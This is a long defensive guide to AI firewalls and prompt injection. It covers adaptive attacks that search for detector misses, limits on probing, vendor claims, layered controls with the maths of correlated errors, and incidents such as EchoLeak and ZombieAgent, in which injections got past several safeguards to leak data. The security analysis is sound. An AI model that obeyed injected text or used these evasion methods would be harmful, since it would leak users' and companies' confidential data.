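Learning from failures helps the attacker. Chen and colleagues' detector missed 5.47% of the original pages. If it had missed revised pages at the same rate, independently each time, an attacker would have had at most a 36% chance of success within eight attempts. The measured success rate was 60%. For 64 attempts, the same calculation gives 97%, but the measured rate was 84%, perhaps because some scenarios were much harder than others.

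Adaptation doesn't always help, though. In initial experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), 10 adaptive turns did no better than 10 independent repeats of the first turn.

The formula covers only the search for the first miss, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it until the vendor fixes the detector, perhaps against other customers of the same product.

### Limits on probing

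Defenders can make repeated attempts slower, riskier or less informative. A rate limit of 10 requests an hour, for example, makes 500 attempts take 50 hours instead of a few minutes. The attacker can still make all of them, so the delay is useful mainly if somebody investigates in the meantime.

Account suspension limits the number of attempts. If an application suspends an account after three flagged requests and the detector misses 0.67% of attacks, an attacker has about a 2% chance of getting one past the detector before the suspension. Making 100 attempts would take 34 accounts. Getting that many is a serious obstacle if accounts belong to employees or paying customers, but a minor one if anyone can open a free account in seconds. Suspension also protects less when the detector is weaker, since a 12% miss rate raises the chance of a miss within three attempts to 32%.

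Suspension also affects innocent users. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 8% of people who each send 100 harmless requests would trigger at least three flags. At 0.1%, the share falls to about 0.015%. In practice, false alarms will cluster among certain users, such as security staff who discuss attacks, so a company should probably have a person review a suspension before it becomes permanent.

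Some experimental evidence suggests that limiting attempts works. In Chen and colleagues' test, allowing eight attempts instead of 64 lowered the attack success rate with the detector in place from 84% to 60%. In Nasr and colleagues' test of Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed at least 22 queries. A strict limit of 20 would have cut the success rate from 90% to 45% or less, unless the attacker had adapted the search to the limit. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that limits helped stronger models considerably but did little for weaker ones. Every attack on one small model succeeded within 10 attempts.

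*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studies defences that limit how many times a user can trigger a flag, and lists them among three effective strategies. The researchers work for Lakera, which sells an AI firewall. They collected 279,000 attacks from an online game in which players try to extract a password from a language model. Their method counts whole sessions, so it records both the share of attackers who never succeed and the share of legitimate users who finish without being blocked. Buyers need both figures to choose a limit. But players lose little when the game blocks them, so they may behave differently from criminals with accounts to protect.

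There appears to be no published measurement of how well account suspension works in commercial use. Automated searches can trigger a very large number of flags, and *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) suggests that monitoring requests in batches could expose these searches.

Alerts on repeated near-misses use the same idea. A near-miss is a text that scores just below the threshold, and a series of similar ones from the same source may mean someone is searching for a gap. To set up these alerts, the customer needs the detector's scores and records of requests that passed. None of the studies above measured how many attacks these alerts catch or how many false alarms they raise.

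Hiding scores from users should slow an automated search. Nasr and colleagues explain that their software would have searched almost at random if it had learned only whether an attack succeeded. But they didn't run the same attack on detectors with and without scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their software could also learn from the assistant's output, and the human competitors succeeded without the detector's scores. Hiding scores from users has little downside as long as the application's developers can still see them.

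These limits work best against direct attacks, where the attacker has an account. In an indirect attack, the flagged text arrives in an employee's session, and suspending the employee would punish the victim. The company should hold back documents from the text's source and look for similar ones. The attacker may get only a few attempts at that company and may not learn why they failed. But an attacker who buys the same firewall can practise on it privately, and attacks developed on open detectors sometimes work on closed ones. The company's rate limits and alerts can't detect this preparation.

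## Why vendors advise using other controls as well

Microsoft tells customers that its AI firewall may miss some attacks and that they should design their applications accordingly. Other vendors are less direct, but several also recommend additional controls. The main technical reason is that detectors make errors. The advice also lowers what customers can expect of the vendor and helps sell its other products.

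### What vendors promise and what they leave to the customer

In describing how it defends its own products against indirect prompt injection, Microsoft (2025) calls Prompt Shields a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes a successful attack less likely but may not catch every attempt. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does, but says that detecting indirect injection deterministically is still an open research problem. It therefore tries to design its systems so that an injection that gets through does not harm customers. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists Prompt Shields as one of ten measures and warns that no single solution is enough.

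AWS sounds more optimistic in its guidance on AI agents, which says that Bedrock Guardrails can be "highly effective" against prompt injection and that customers can improve on this with further layers of defence. In Li and colleagues' test, AWS's product missed about one attack in eight.

Google Cloud's sales page for Model Armor makes a bolder claim, advertising "comprehensive protections against prompt injection". In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 test, an adaptive attack succeeded in 90% of scenarios when Model Armor protected an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Comprehensive" may refer to the kinds of attack the product looks for, but a buyer could easily take it to mean how many attacks the product catches.

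Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* describes the possible attacks as nearly endless because people can phrase the same thing in so many ways. Besides guardrails, Cloudflare lists prompt validation and data loss prevention, which looks for confidential data leaving a company.

In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) says that Firewall for AI, a product from his employer, the network company Akamai, stops threats throughout an attack, starting when the attacker is still asking what an assistant can do. His team studied more than 170 assistants and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive data but still reveal its tools and limits. But Akamai had not yet released its dedicated detector for questions about what an assistant can do when Meiri wrote, and he gives no miss rate for any kind of attack.

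| Product | What the vendor says it does | What the customer has to do | Other controls the vendor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | Detects direct and indirect prompt injection | Make the application block flagged prompts or respond in another way | Restricted permissions, marking of external text, blocking of known leak routes, user approval |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Detects jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage | Choose whether the filter blocks or only detects, and secure the application | Input validation, secure coding |
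| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Identifies and blocks prompt injection and jailbreaks | Choose the filters and the confidence level for each | Google's Sensitive Data Protection |
| Firewall for AI (Meiri) | Checks prompts and responses for injection, jailbreaks and exposed data | Set policies and choose whether to monitor, modify or deny | Akamai's products for network segmentation and for protecting staff and applications |

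### Errors an attacker can search for

Organisations that don't sell AI firewalls give the same technical reason for using other controls. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against the popular comparison between the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, and programmers can prevent this completely by keeping commands and data apart. Language models have no such separation, so he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

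He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged user can trick into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". A company can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If it can't accept the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

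David C tells security teams that the risk of prompt injection "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance", and warns them about products that claim to stop it. He is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. This criticism applies more to written rules than to trained classifiers, which recognise some new wordings. But Protect AI v2, a trained classifier, missed more than half of the attacks it had previously caught after Hackett and colleagues changed the words.

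OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people, and that "AI firewalling" does not usually catch them. A detector would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, if the supplier's contract includes a request to send a copy to the supplier's new accountants, the detector can't determine whether those accountants exist.

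OpenAI describes one attack of this type, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. It gives no figures for how often firewalls miss such attacks. OpenAI also has an interest in the argument, because it sells agents and credits its own safety training with defeating most of the attacks it knows about. But it doesn't claim that training is enough. In December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

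The high detection rates for prompt injection in Waibl and colleagues' comparison are consistent with OpenAI's position, because a detector can do well on public datasets from 2023 and 2024 and still miss a plausible business email written for one particular assistant.

In August, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first for the third year running. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. In the previous edition, as quoted in *OWASP LLM01:2025*, OWASP had already said it was "unclear if there are fool-proof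 methods of prevention". OWASP has industry sponsors, but a developer can restrict a model's permissions without buying anything from those sponsors.

### Who is responsible

The vendor's second reason is contractual. In *Prompt injection security*, AWS says it is responsible for securing its data centres, its networks and the Bedrock service, while customers are responsible for preventing prompt injection in their own applications. AWS compares this with SQL injection, where it supplies a secure database and customers have to write code that uses it safely.

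David C calls this comparison with SQL injection dangerous. It reasonably describes who writes the code, since AWS can't control which documents a customer's assistant reads or what its tools may do. But unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no complete remedy for the customer to apply. A company could switch on every filter AWS offers, follow all of its advice and still suffer an attack that AWS's documentation treats as the customer's responsibility.

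The customer's agreement with AWS determines who would bear the loss, because documentation isn't a contract. The documentation's wording still affects what a customer can reasonably say it expected. Microsoft's statement that a probabilistic defence may not detect every attack is technically accurate, and it would also make it harder for a customer to argue that Microsoft had promised complete protection. Google's "comprehensive protections" sounds more like a promise, but many software contracts exclude claims made in marketing. A buyer who relies on such a claim should have it written into the contract.

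### Selling the other layers

Vendors also have a commercial reason to recommend several layers, because many of them sell more than one. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* recommends defence in depth and names two more Microsoft products, Defender for Cloud and Purview, which manages sensitive data. Meiri warns that a manipulated model is more dangerous without enough barriers between parts of a network (segmentation), and ends by listing Akamai's segmentation product. Cloudflare sells data loss prevention as well as a firewall.

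Companies that criticise AI firewalls can have the same motive. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* states that content firewalls fail against adaptive attacks. It adds that separate controls can't detect attacks that unfold in several steps, and that customers need a "unified security graph", which Wiz, a cloud security company, sells.

Advice that benefits a vendor can still be right, and one way to check it is to see whether organisations with nothing to sell agree. NCSC and OWASP both recommend limiting what the model can do, which supports Microsoft's advice to give agents as few privileges as possible. Their support doesn't extend to Purview or any other particular product, and customers may be able to set these limits with the access controls they already have.

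The extra layers also take money and time, even if the customer buys nothing. Microsoft acknowledges that they make an application more complex, can slow it down and may block legitimate actions. A company that adds several detectors has to measure their combined false positive rate, since any one of them can interrupt a harmless request.

### Whether a firewall gives false confidence

Critics argue a filter that fails under attack can leave a company feeling safer than it is. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* describes guardrails as the most common defence against prompt injection but says they have so far fallen short. Wiz's claim about adaptive attacks has good support, because most attacks succeeded against all four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

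Defenders reply that a firewall removes cheap attacks, makes the remaining ones more expensive and produces useful logs.

Whether a firewall stops low-effort attacks depends on the product. F5's firewall blocked more than 99% of the prompt injections in a test that F5 commissioned. But Model Armor made almost no difference to the single prewritten attack that Nasr and colleagues tried on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though such an attack takes very little effort. PIGuard stopped the same attack every time, but it also prevented many tasks from being completed.

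The claim that a detector makes attackers work harder is easier to support. In Chen and colleagues' test of a browser agent, an attacker with eight attempts succeeded 79% of the time without the detector. With the detector, the attacker would have needed about 40 attempts, five times as many, to reach the same rate, assuming the success rate rose evenly with each doubling of attempts between eight and 64. That's a small obstacle for software that can make thousands of attempts an hour, but a larger one if each attempt is an email that an employee might notice and report.

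Logs can help too. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, notes that some attacks become visible only in statistics across many requests, such as a coordinated attempt to overload a system. David C recommends logging because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and the early failures may reveal it. But the records he has in mind, such as the model's full input and output and its tool calls, don't require an AI firewall. The firewall adds a label to each text, and staff can use the labels only if there aren't too many false alarms.

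This evidence doesn't settle whether firewalls make companies careless, and there appears to be no published study of the question. But the measurements show how much damage carelessness could do. Suppose a company's expected loss is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. Chen and colleagues' detector blocked 94.53% of injections in their original wording, so a company that relied on this figure might think it could let the assistant do things 18 times as damaging and be no worse off. Against an attacker with 64 attempts, however, the detector reduced successful attacks by only a tenth, so an 11% increase in the potential damage would cancel the benefit.

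Both sides can therefore be right, because a firewall reduces risk if the company leaves the assistant's permissions as they were but can increase it if the company treats the detection rate as a reason to expand them.

### When an evasion counts as a vulnerability

A researcher who finds a way past a detector usually reports it privately and gives the vendor time to respond before publishing. The vendor then decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, which it should fix, or the kind of error any statistical detector makes.

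Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through images in a model's output, Microsoft blocked that route in ordinary software. It then looked for variants and blocked other routes, including certain untrusted links. These fixes work even if the detector still misses the injected text.

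An evasion of the detector alone is harder to classify, because the missed text may have no effect. Microsoft rated Mindgard's report on Prompt Shields as moderately severe and worked on fixes, while Meta closed Trendyol's report on LlamaFirewall as "informative". A vendor can reasonably object that a product with a known miss rate will miss some texts and that not every example deserves its own patch, though a researcher can reply that customers bought the product to catch these texts.

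A detector's stated miss rate can help distinguish an expected miss from a systematic weakness. If a detector misses 5% of attacks, someone who tries 20 unrelated attacks has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, so a single example gives the vendor no new information. But if one alteration gets 10 of the 20 past the detector, chance is not a plausible explanation. If errors are independent, the probability of 10 or more misses is about one in 90 million. The stated rate then doesn't apply to text altered in that way, and the vendor should tell customers so, even if it prefers not to call the problem a vulnerability.

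Vendors often respond to an evasion by retraining. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI does this with its browser agent. An automated attacker searches for new kinds of attack, and OpenAI trains the agent on those that succeed and uses the records to improve its monitoring. Microsoft says it continually updates Prompt Shields for new techniques. Retraining a cloud detector protects every customer without any work by them, but it may not stop new variants, and it can raise the false positive rate.

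The classification also affects public statistics. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP based three-quarters of its ranking on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. By incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it so hard that few clean attacks reach the databases. The low count can't show that the defences are working, although Invicti, a security vendor, goes further than OWASP and takes it as a sign that they are. If vendors treat many evasions as expected errors, those evasions may never enter a vulnerability database, and victims may not recognise an injection that produced an ordinary-looking email.

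### What to ask for in writing

A buyer can't expect a vendor to guarantee that nothing will get through, and should be suspicious of one that does. It can ask for specific statements that it can check or enforce:

- The miss rate and false positive rate at the recommended settings, with the date, the product version, the number and source of the attacks, and the definition of success. If the vendor has run adaptive tests, it should also state how many attempts the attacker had and what feedback it received.
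- Which texts the product inspects by default and what the customer has to configure.
- Known gaps, including languages the vendor hasn't tested, attacks spread over several messages, and any limit on the length of text.
- Which reports the vendor accepts as vulnerabilities, how quickly it responds, and whether it tells customers about an evasion that it has classed as an expected error.
- How much notice customers get before the detector changes, and whether they can test the new version on their own traffic first.
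- Whether the customer may test the product and share the results with its auditors, insurers and regulators, since some licences forbid publication.
- Which other controls the vendor assumes the customer has, and whether the product works with those of other companies.
- Whether any service commitment or compensation covers missed attacks, or only periods when the service is unavailable.

Some vendors will refuse to give a miss rate because it depends on the attacks. That's a fair reason not to guarantee a rate, but a vendor can still disclose the results of its own tests and how it ran them. A buyer who gets no figures should set the assistant's permissions as if there were no firewall.

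## How to combine an AI firewall with other controls

A company should choose its controls based on the harm it wants to prevent. For the assistant that reads contracts and sends email, the worst outcome may be that confidential files reach an outsider. For that to happen, hostile text has to reach the model, the model has to follow it, the assistant has to have access to the files, and the application has to send them. An AI firewall mainly addresses the first condition. Other controls address the rest, and some of them don't depend on recognising the attack.

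Different harms need different controls. A list of permitted recipients keeps files from outsiders, but it does not stop an injection from making the assistant delete a folder or misstate a payment date in a summary. For each serious harm, the company should find the last point at which ordinary software could still prevent it and put a control there.

### Controls on what the model reads

The first step is standardising the input, which stops disguises that rely on unusual characters. This can damage text in some languages and has no effect on an attack in ordinary words. The application can also remove parts of a document that the assistant doesn't need. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, now strips some links and embedded images from external content.

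Detection comes next. It stops many known attacks, but it raises false alarms, adds delay and fees, and fails against new wordings. Checking the output as well doesn't catch everything the input filters miss. When Unit 42 compared the guardrails of several platforms, some harmful answers got past both the input and output filters.

Separating trusted from untrusted content is meant to stop the model from taking instructions from a document. The easiest method is to mark external text and tell the model not to obey it, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually defeated this. Another method is to train the model to rank its sources of instructions. Red Hat reports that such training brought improvements of 10% to 63%, depending on the benchmark, but success rates still ranged from 72% to about 95%. A newer technique called ASIDE lets the application label each piece of text as instruction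 or data, and the model then represents the two differently inside its network. It only works with models fine-tuned for it.

A stronger design uses two models. The first reads the untrusted document but has no tools, and it may return only values of fixed types, such as a date, an amount or a choice from a list. The second has the tools but receives only those values. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a date field, so this design blocks some indirect injections completely. But an attacker can still supply a false date, and a free-text field would let instructions through. Developers also have to build the design into each application, and the second model may complete fewer tasks because it has less context.

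The contract assistant shows the difficulty, because its summary is free text. The application itself could paste the summary into the email without passing it to the model that chooses the recipient. An injection could then still corrupt the summary, but it could not redirect the email.

### Controls on what the assistant can do

An action control is a rule, enforced in ordinary software, on what a model may read, call or send, whatever text it has received.

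Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. If the contract assistant can open only the supplier's folder, an injection can't make it fetch the payroll files. The company has to set up and review these permissions, and the assistant becomes less helpful with unexpected requests. The control often weakens over time as staff add permissions and nobody removes them. Even when the control works, it only limits the damage, since the supplier's folder may itself be confidential.

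Red Hat describes a rule under which an assistant may have any two of the following, but never all three: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. The contract assistant has all three. The company could let it draft the email and have the employee send it. The rule depends on correct labels, which can become outdated because a source that was trustworthy last year may contain hostile text today.

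An allow-list names the tools, addresses or websites that the assistant may use, and the application refuses all others. This stops an injection from sending data to an unlisted address, however persuasive the injected text is. Someone has to maintain the list, and employees lose time whenever a legitimate recipient is missing. The list also can't prevent misuse of the destinations on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) warns that even trusted apps carry risk if administrators can't verify who will see what the assistant posts there.

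Lists of permitted websites can also fail because a permitted site may forward a request to another site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. OpenAI therefore checks the exact web address. ChatGPT opens it automatically only if it already appears in an index of public pages, compiled without access to users' conversations. Such an address is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. The check doesn't make the page trustworthy, so hostile instructions on it can still reach ChatGPT.

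Code-based checks examine the model's output before anyone sees it or another program acts on it. They can remove links to unlisted sites, reject text that isn't in the required format, and search for passwords or card numbers. These checks are fast and predictable, but they sometimes delete legitimate content and find only what programmers have thought to describe. Deep and colleagues' exact-match filter, for instance, would have missed a paraphrased secret.

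### Approval, logging and response

Human approval can catch misuse that no list covers, such as the wrong attachment going to an approved recipient. It takes staff time, and people pay less attention as the requests multiply. Suppose an employee reviews 50 emails a day, 250 days a year, and one email that year is malicious. The employee has to spot one bad request in 12,500. If the application asks only about new recipients and sensitive attachments, the employee might review two requests a day and have to spot one in 500. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments, because a description written by the model could be part of the attack.

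Logging shortens an attack only if somebody reads the alerts and can switch the assistant off. If the application allows at most *r* emails an hour and staff stop the assistant *T* hours after the first harmful one, the attacker can send about *rT* emails. At ten emails an hour, that is 20 emails if staff need two hours and 720 if they need three days. Logs also take up staff time and contain confidential text that the company has to protect.

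A company may have no logs from the system where an attack does its harm. The security company Radware (2026) found a flaw in ChatGPT, which it named ZombieAgent, that let malicious actions run entirely in OpenAI's cloud. A customer's own devices and network would have recorded nothing, so a buyer should check which records the provider supplies and how soon they arrive. The flaw could also leave malicious rules in the assistant's long-term memory, so responding to an attack has to include checking and clearing that memory.

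### When a second layer adds little

Suppose the first layer misses a share *m* of attacks, and the second misses a share *c* of the attacks that passed the first. Together they miss *m* × *c*. If each layer misses 10% and their errors are independent, *c* is also 10% and the pair misses 1%. If the second layer instead misses 80% of what passes the first, the pair misses 8%. The second layer could miss 10% when tested alone in both cases, so a buyer can't use separate tests of each layer to tell which case applies.

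Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the layers' miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of attacks that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. The share of attacks that gets past both layers is then 1% if the correlation is zero, 8% if it is about 0.78, and 10% if it is perfect, in which case the second layer catches nothing that the first one missed.

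Detectors developed independently can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard, and each of two detectors misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, for an overall miss rate of 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the pair misses 67% of the hard attacks and 6.8% of all attacks. The pair would miss only 1% of all attacks if the errors were independent across the whole set.

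Similar detectors can also share a specific weakness. In October 2025, OpenAI released Guardrails, an open-source set of safeguards in which language models act as judges. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) of HiddenLayer report that an attacker can compromise the judge and the protected model in the same way if both are the same type of model. They got harmful output past the safeguards and, according to Hackread's *OpenAI's Guardrails Can Be Bypassed by Simple Prompt Injection Attack*, an indirect injection as well. Their demonstration shows that the judge and the model can fail together, but not how often they would in normal use.

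Using another company's model as the judge may help less than a buyer would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models share a developer or base architecture, which favours using a different supplier. But it also found a stronger correlation between more accurate models, which are the ones a buyer would want.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the problem for controls that check an AI agent's proposed actions. Yang compared a set of 174 written rules with four language-model judges on 560 actions that a control should stop.

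| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Written rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each judge missed 59 actions, and 29 of these were the same. The rules missed only seven of the 59 actions that one judge missed. Yang also tried a judge from another vendor, and its errors correlated with the other judges' errors about as strongly as theirs did with each other.

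These results favour combining different methods, but the rules have to suit the application. The rules missed 53% of 87 actions involving cloud services and other areas they weren't written for. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth but added no protection to any group of three judges, because the judges already caught the same actions. Nobody adapted the actions to the controls in Yang's test, but an attacker who knows the rules can look for an action that none of them covers. The data can't prove that the rules and judges are independent, although Yang detected no correlation between them.

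Adding layers tends to increase false alarms even when it barely reduces missed attacks. If two detectors each flag 1% of harmless inputs and either can block, together they block between 1% and 2%. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate measurements of seven safeguards that the combined stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. It also let through more attacks than the separate measurements implied, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

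### An email assistant in numbers

In an invented example of a detector combined with an allow-list, attackers send an email assistant 1,000 messages containing injections. The detector misses 10% of them, and the model follows 20% of those, which leaves 20 attempts to send data out for the allow-list to check. An adaptive attacker then raises the miss rate to 90%. If the model still follows 20% of the injections it receives, the allow-list has 180 attempts to check.

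| Stage | Original messages | Adapted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Injected messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the detector | 100 | 900 |
| Attempts to send data out | 20 | 180 |
| Emails sent to addresses off the list | 0 | 0 |
| Emails sent to permitted addresses, if 10% of attempts name one | 2 | 18 |

If the application enforces the list correctly, neither the 20 attempts nor the 180 can send data to an unlisted address, because the application checks the address and ignores the wording of the message.

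The last row of the table depends on which addresses the attacker chooses as well as on the list of permitted addresses. An attacker who knows the list could direct all 180 attempts at addresses on it. This helps only an attacker who can read mail sent to those addresses, but in the contract example the supplier may be both the attacker and a permitted recipient. The company can reduce the risk by making the list depend on the task. If the employee asks the assistant to email the summary to the finance team, the application should record that choice before the model reads the contract and permit only the finance team's address for that request.

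### What tests of combinations have found

F5 reports that its web firewall scored 19% against attacks on language models in a SecureIQLab test, and 97% with AI Guardrails added. The attacks were prompt injections and attempts to exploit unsafe handling of a model's output. The result shows that a web firewall alone is a poor defence against these attacks. It is weaker evidence of the value of using both products, because F5 doesn't give a score for AI Guardrails alone. If the scores are shares of attacks blocked, AI Guardrails alone could score anywhere from 78% (if the two products block entirely different attacks) to 97% (if the web firewall adds nothing). F5 gives a false-alarm result for the web firewall but none for the combination.

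FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, built its own stack from an input filter, a safety-trained model and an output filter. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested it with jailbreaks on questions about catastrophic weapons, and counted a success if the system gave a harmful answer. Conventional attacks never succeeded. An attack designed to defeat the layers one after another succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see which layer had blocked a request. An attack developed on one system and used on another without that information succeeded 33% of the time.

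McKenzie and colleagues let the filters flag 15% of harmless requests, far more than a business could tolerate, so a stack with normal settings might do worse. But they also used smaller models than commercial systems probably do, so a commercial stack might do better. None of the three layers was an action control, so the result doesn't apply to rules about recipients or permissions.

The study recommends that an application give the same response, after the same delay, whichever layer blocks a request. This takes little effort and removes information that helped the attacker. The study also recommends keeping filter models separate from publicly available ones. A company that adds an open detector as its second layer gives attackers an exact copy to practise on, which partly offsets the benefit of a second detector.

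### How action controls fail

An action control can fail because its rule misses a case or because another part of the application lets an attacker bypass it. Outside researchers have found such flaws in products from Microsoft and OpenAI.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email from an outsider make the assistant leak a company's internal data without the employee clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's detector, as well as a filter that removed links from the output and a list of permitted web domains. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, announced it on 11 June, and said there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

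Microsoft's three controls were of different kinds, an approach Yang's results would support, but one attack defeated them all. An attacker who can work on each control separately doesn't need them to share a weakness. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They worked from public accounts and ran no experiments, but their reasoning is sound, because this restriction would have kept the hostile text and the confidential data out of the same prompt. However, it would also make the assistant miss relevant information from customers and suppliers.

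OpenAI had limited how ChatGPT could use web addresses so that an injection couldn't send data out through them. Radware found a flaw, ZombieAgent, that still let an injection do this, and showed that the attack could spread through email to other people. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, and Radware published the finding in January 2026. Tom's Hardware Italia reports that ChatGPT now refuses to open a link from an email unless the address is in a known public index or the user has supplied it in the chat. The new rule is stricter because it controls which addresses ChatGPT may open at all.

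Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people with especially sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the setting uses fixed rules to switch off features that could send data out, including live web browsing, file downloads, Agent Mode and Deep Research. OpenAI doesn't consider it necessary for most people. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop an injection from reaching the model or distorting an answer. The software developer Willison (2026) considers it a crucial advantage that no AI system evaluates the rules, since an attacker could subvert one. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly prevent a determined attacker from extracting data.

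In November 2026, the press reported that Check Point had found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. An attacker could use the flaw to expose conversations, show fake login pages or offer malware. The weakness was in the part of the application that displays web pages written by ChatGPT, not in the model. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that Check Point's technique stopped working after OpenAI removed two permissions on 18 September. Data could leak without a click only in an older desktop app. In TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, Check Point concludes that companies should examine the software around the model as well as the model itself. Check Point sells such protection, but its finding supports the advice.

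In all three cases, customers had to wait for the vendor to close the gap, and until then they could only limit what data the assistant could read. A company should therefore restrict that access even if the product also restricts where data can go.

### How to test the whole stack

The company should test a copy of the application with invented data, test mailboxes and the same permissions as the real one.

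1. **Define harm in a way that software can check.** For example, did a planted file reach an outside mailbox? Include ordinary tasks, to measure how much legitimate work the controls prevent.

2. **Run the attacks and tasks with no controls, then with all of them.** The difference shows what the whole stack achieves. Record harmful actions separately from missed detections.

3. **Switch the controls off one at a time.** The increase in harm shows what each control adds to the others. If harm doesn't increase, the control may be redundant, or the test attacks may never have reached it. Two controls can also cover for each other, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both causes serious harm. Controls that guard against the same harm therefore need a test with both switched off.

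4. **Assume that the detector has missed.** Set the firewall to log without blocking, so that every injection reaches the model. Then assume that the model has obeyed, and have a script request the forbidden actions directly. The application should refuse them all.

5. **Let a skilled tester who knows the design attack the complete stack.** State in advance how many attempts the tester has and what feedback the application gives.

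6. **Measure the time to notice.** Run some attacks without warning the security staff. Record how long it takes for an alert to appear, for a person to read it and for that person to stop the assistant. Count the harmful actions completed by then.

The third and fifth steps can lead to different conclusions about the same control. The next table applies both steps to the invented email assistant, assuming that 10% of attempts name a permitted address and that every email sent is harmful.

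| Controls switched on | Harmful emails, original messages | Harmful emails, adapted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and list | 2 | 18 |
| List only | 20 | 20 |
| Detector only | 20 | 180 |
| Neither | 200 | 200 |

Against the original messages, the detector and the list of permitted addresses seem equally valuable, since each alone prevents 90% of the harm. After the attacker adapts to the detector, the list still prevents 90%, but the detector prevents only 10%. A tester should also let the attacker adapt to the list, because it would prevent less harm if more attempts named permitted addresses.

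The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the firewall or the assistant's tools. It may not always know about a change. In Yang's study, a provider answered 50 of 112 batches of requests with a different model version than the one requested, and in 36 of these the only sign was the model name recorded with each response. The application should log that name for every call, so that staff can tell when their test results no longer apply to the system in use.
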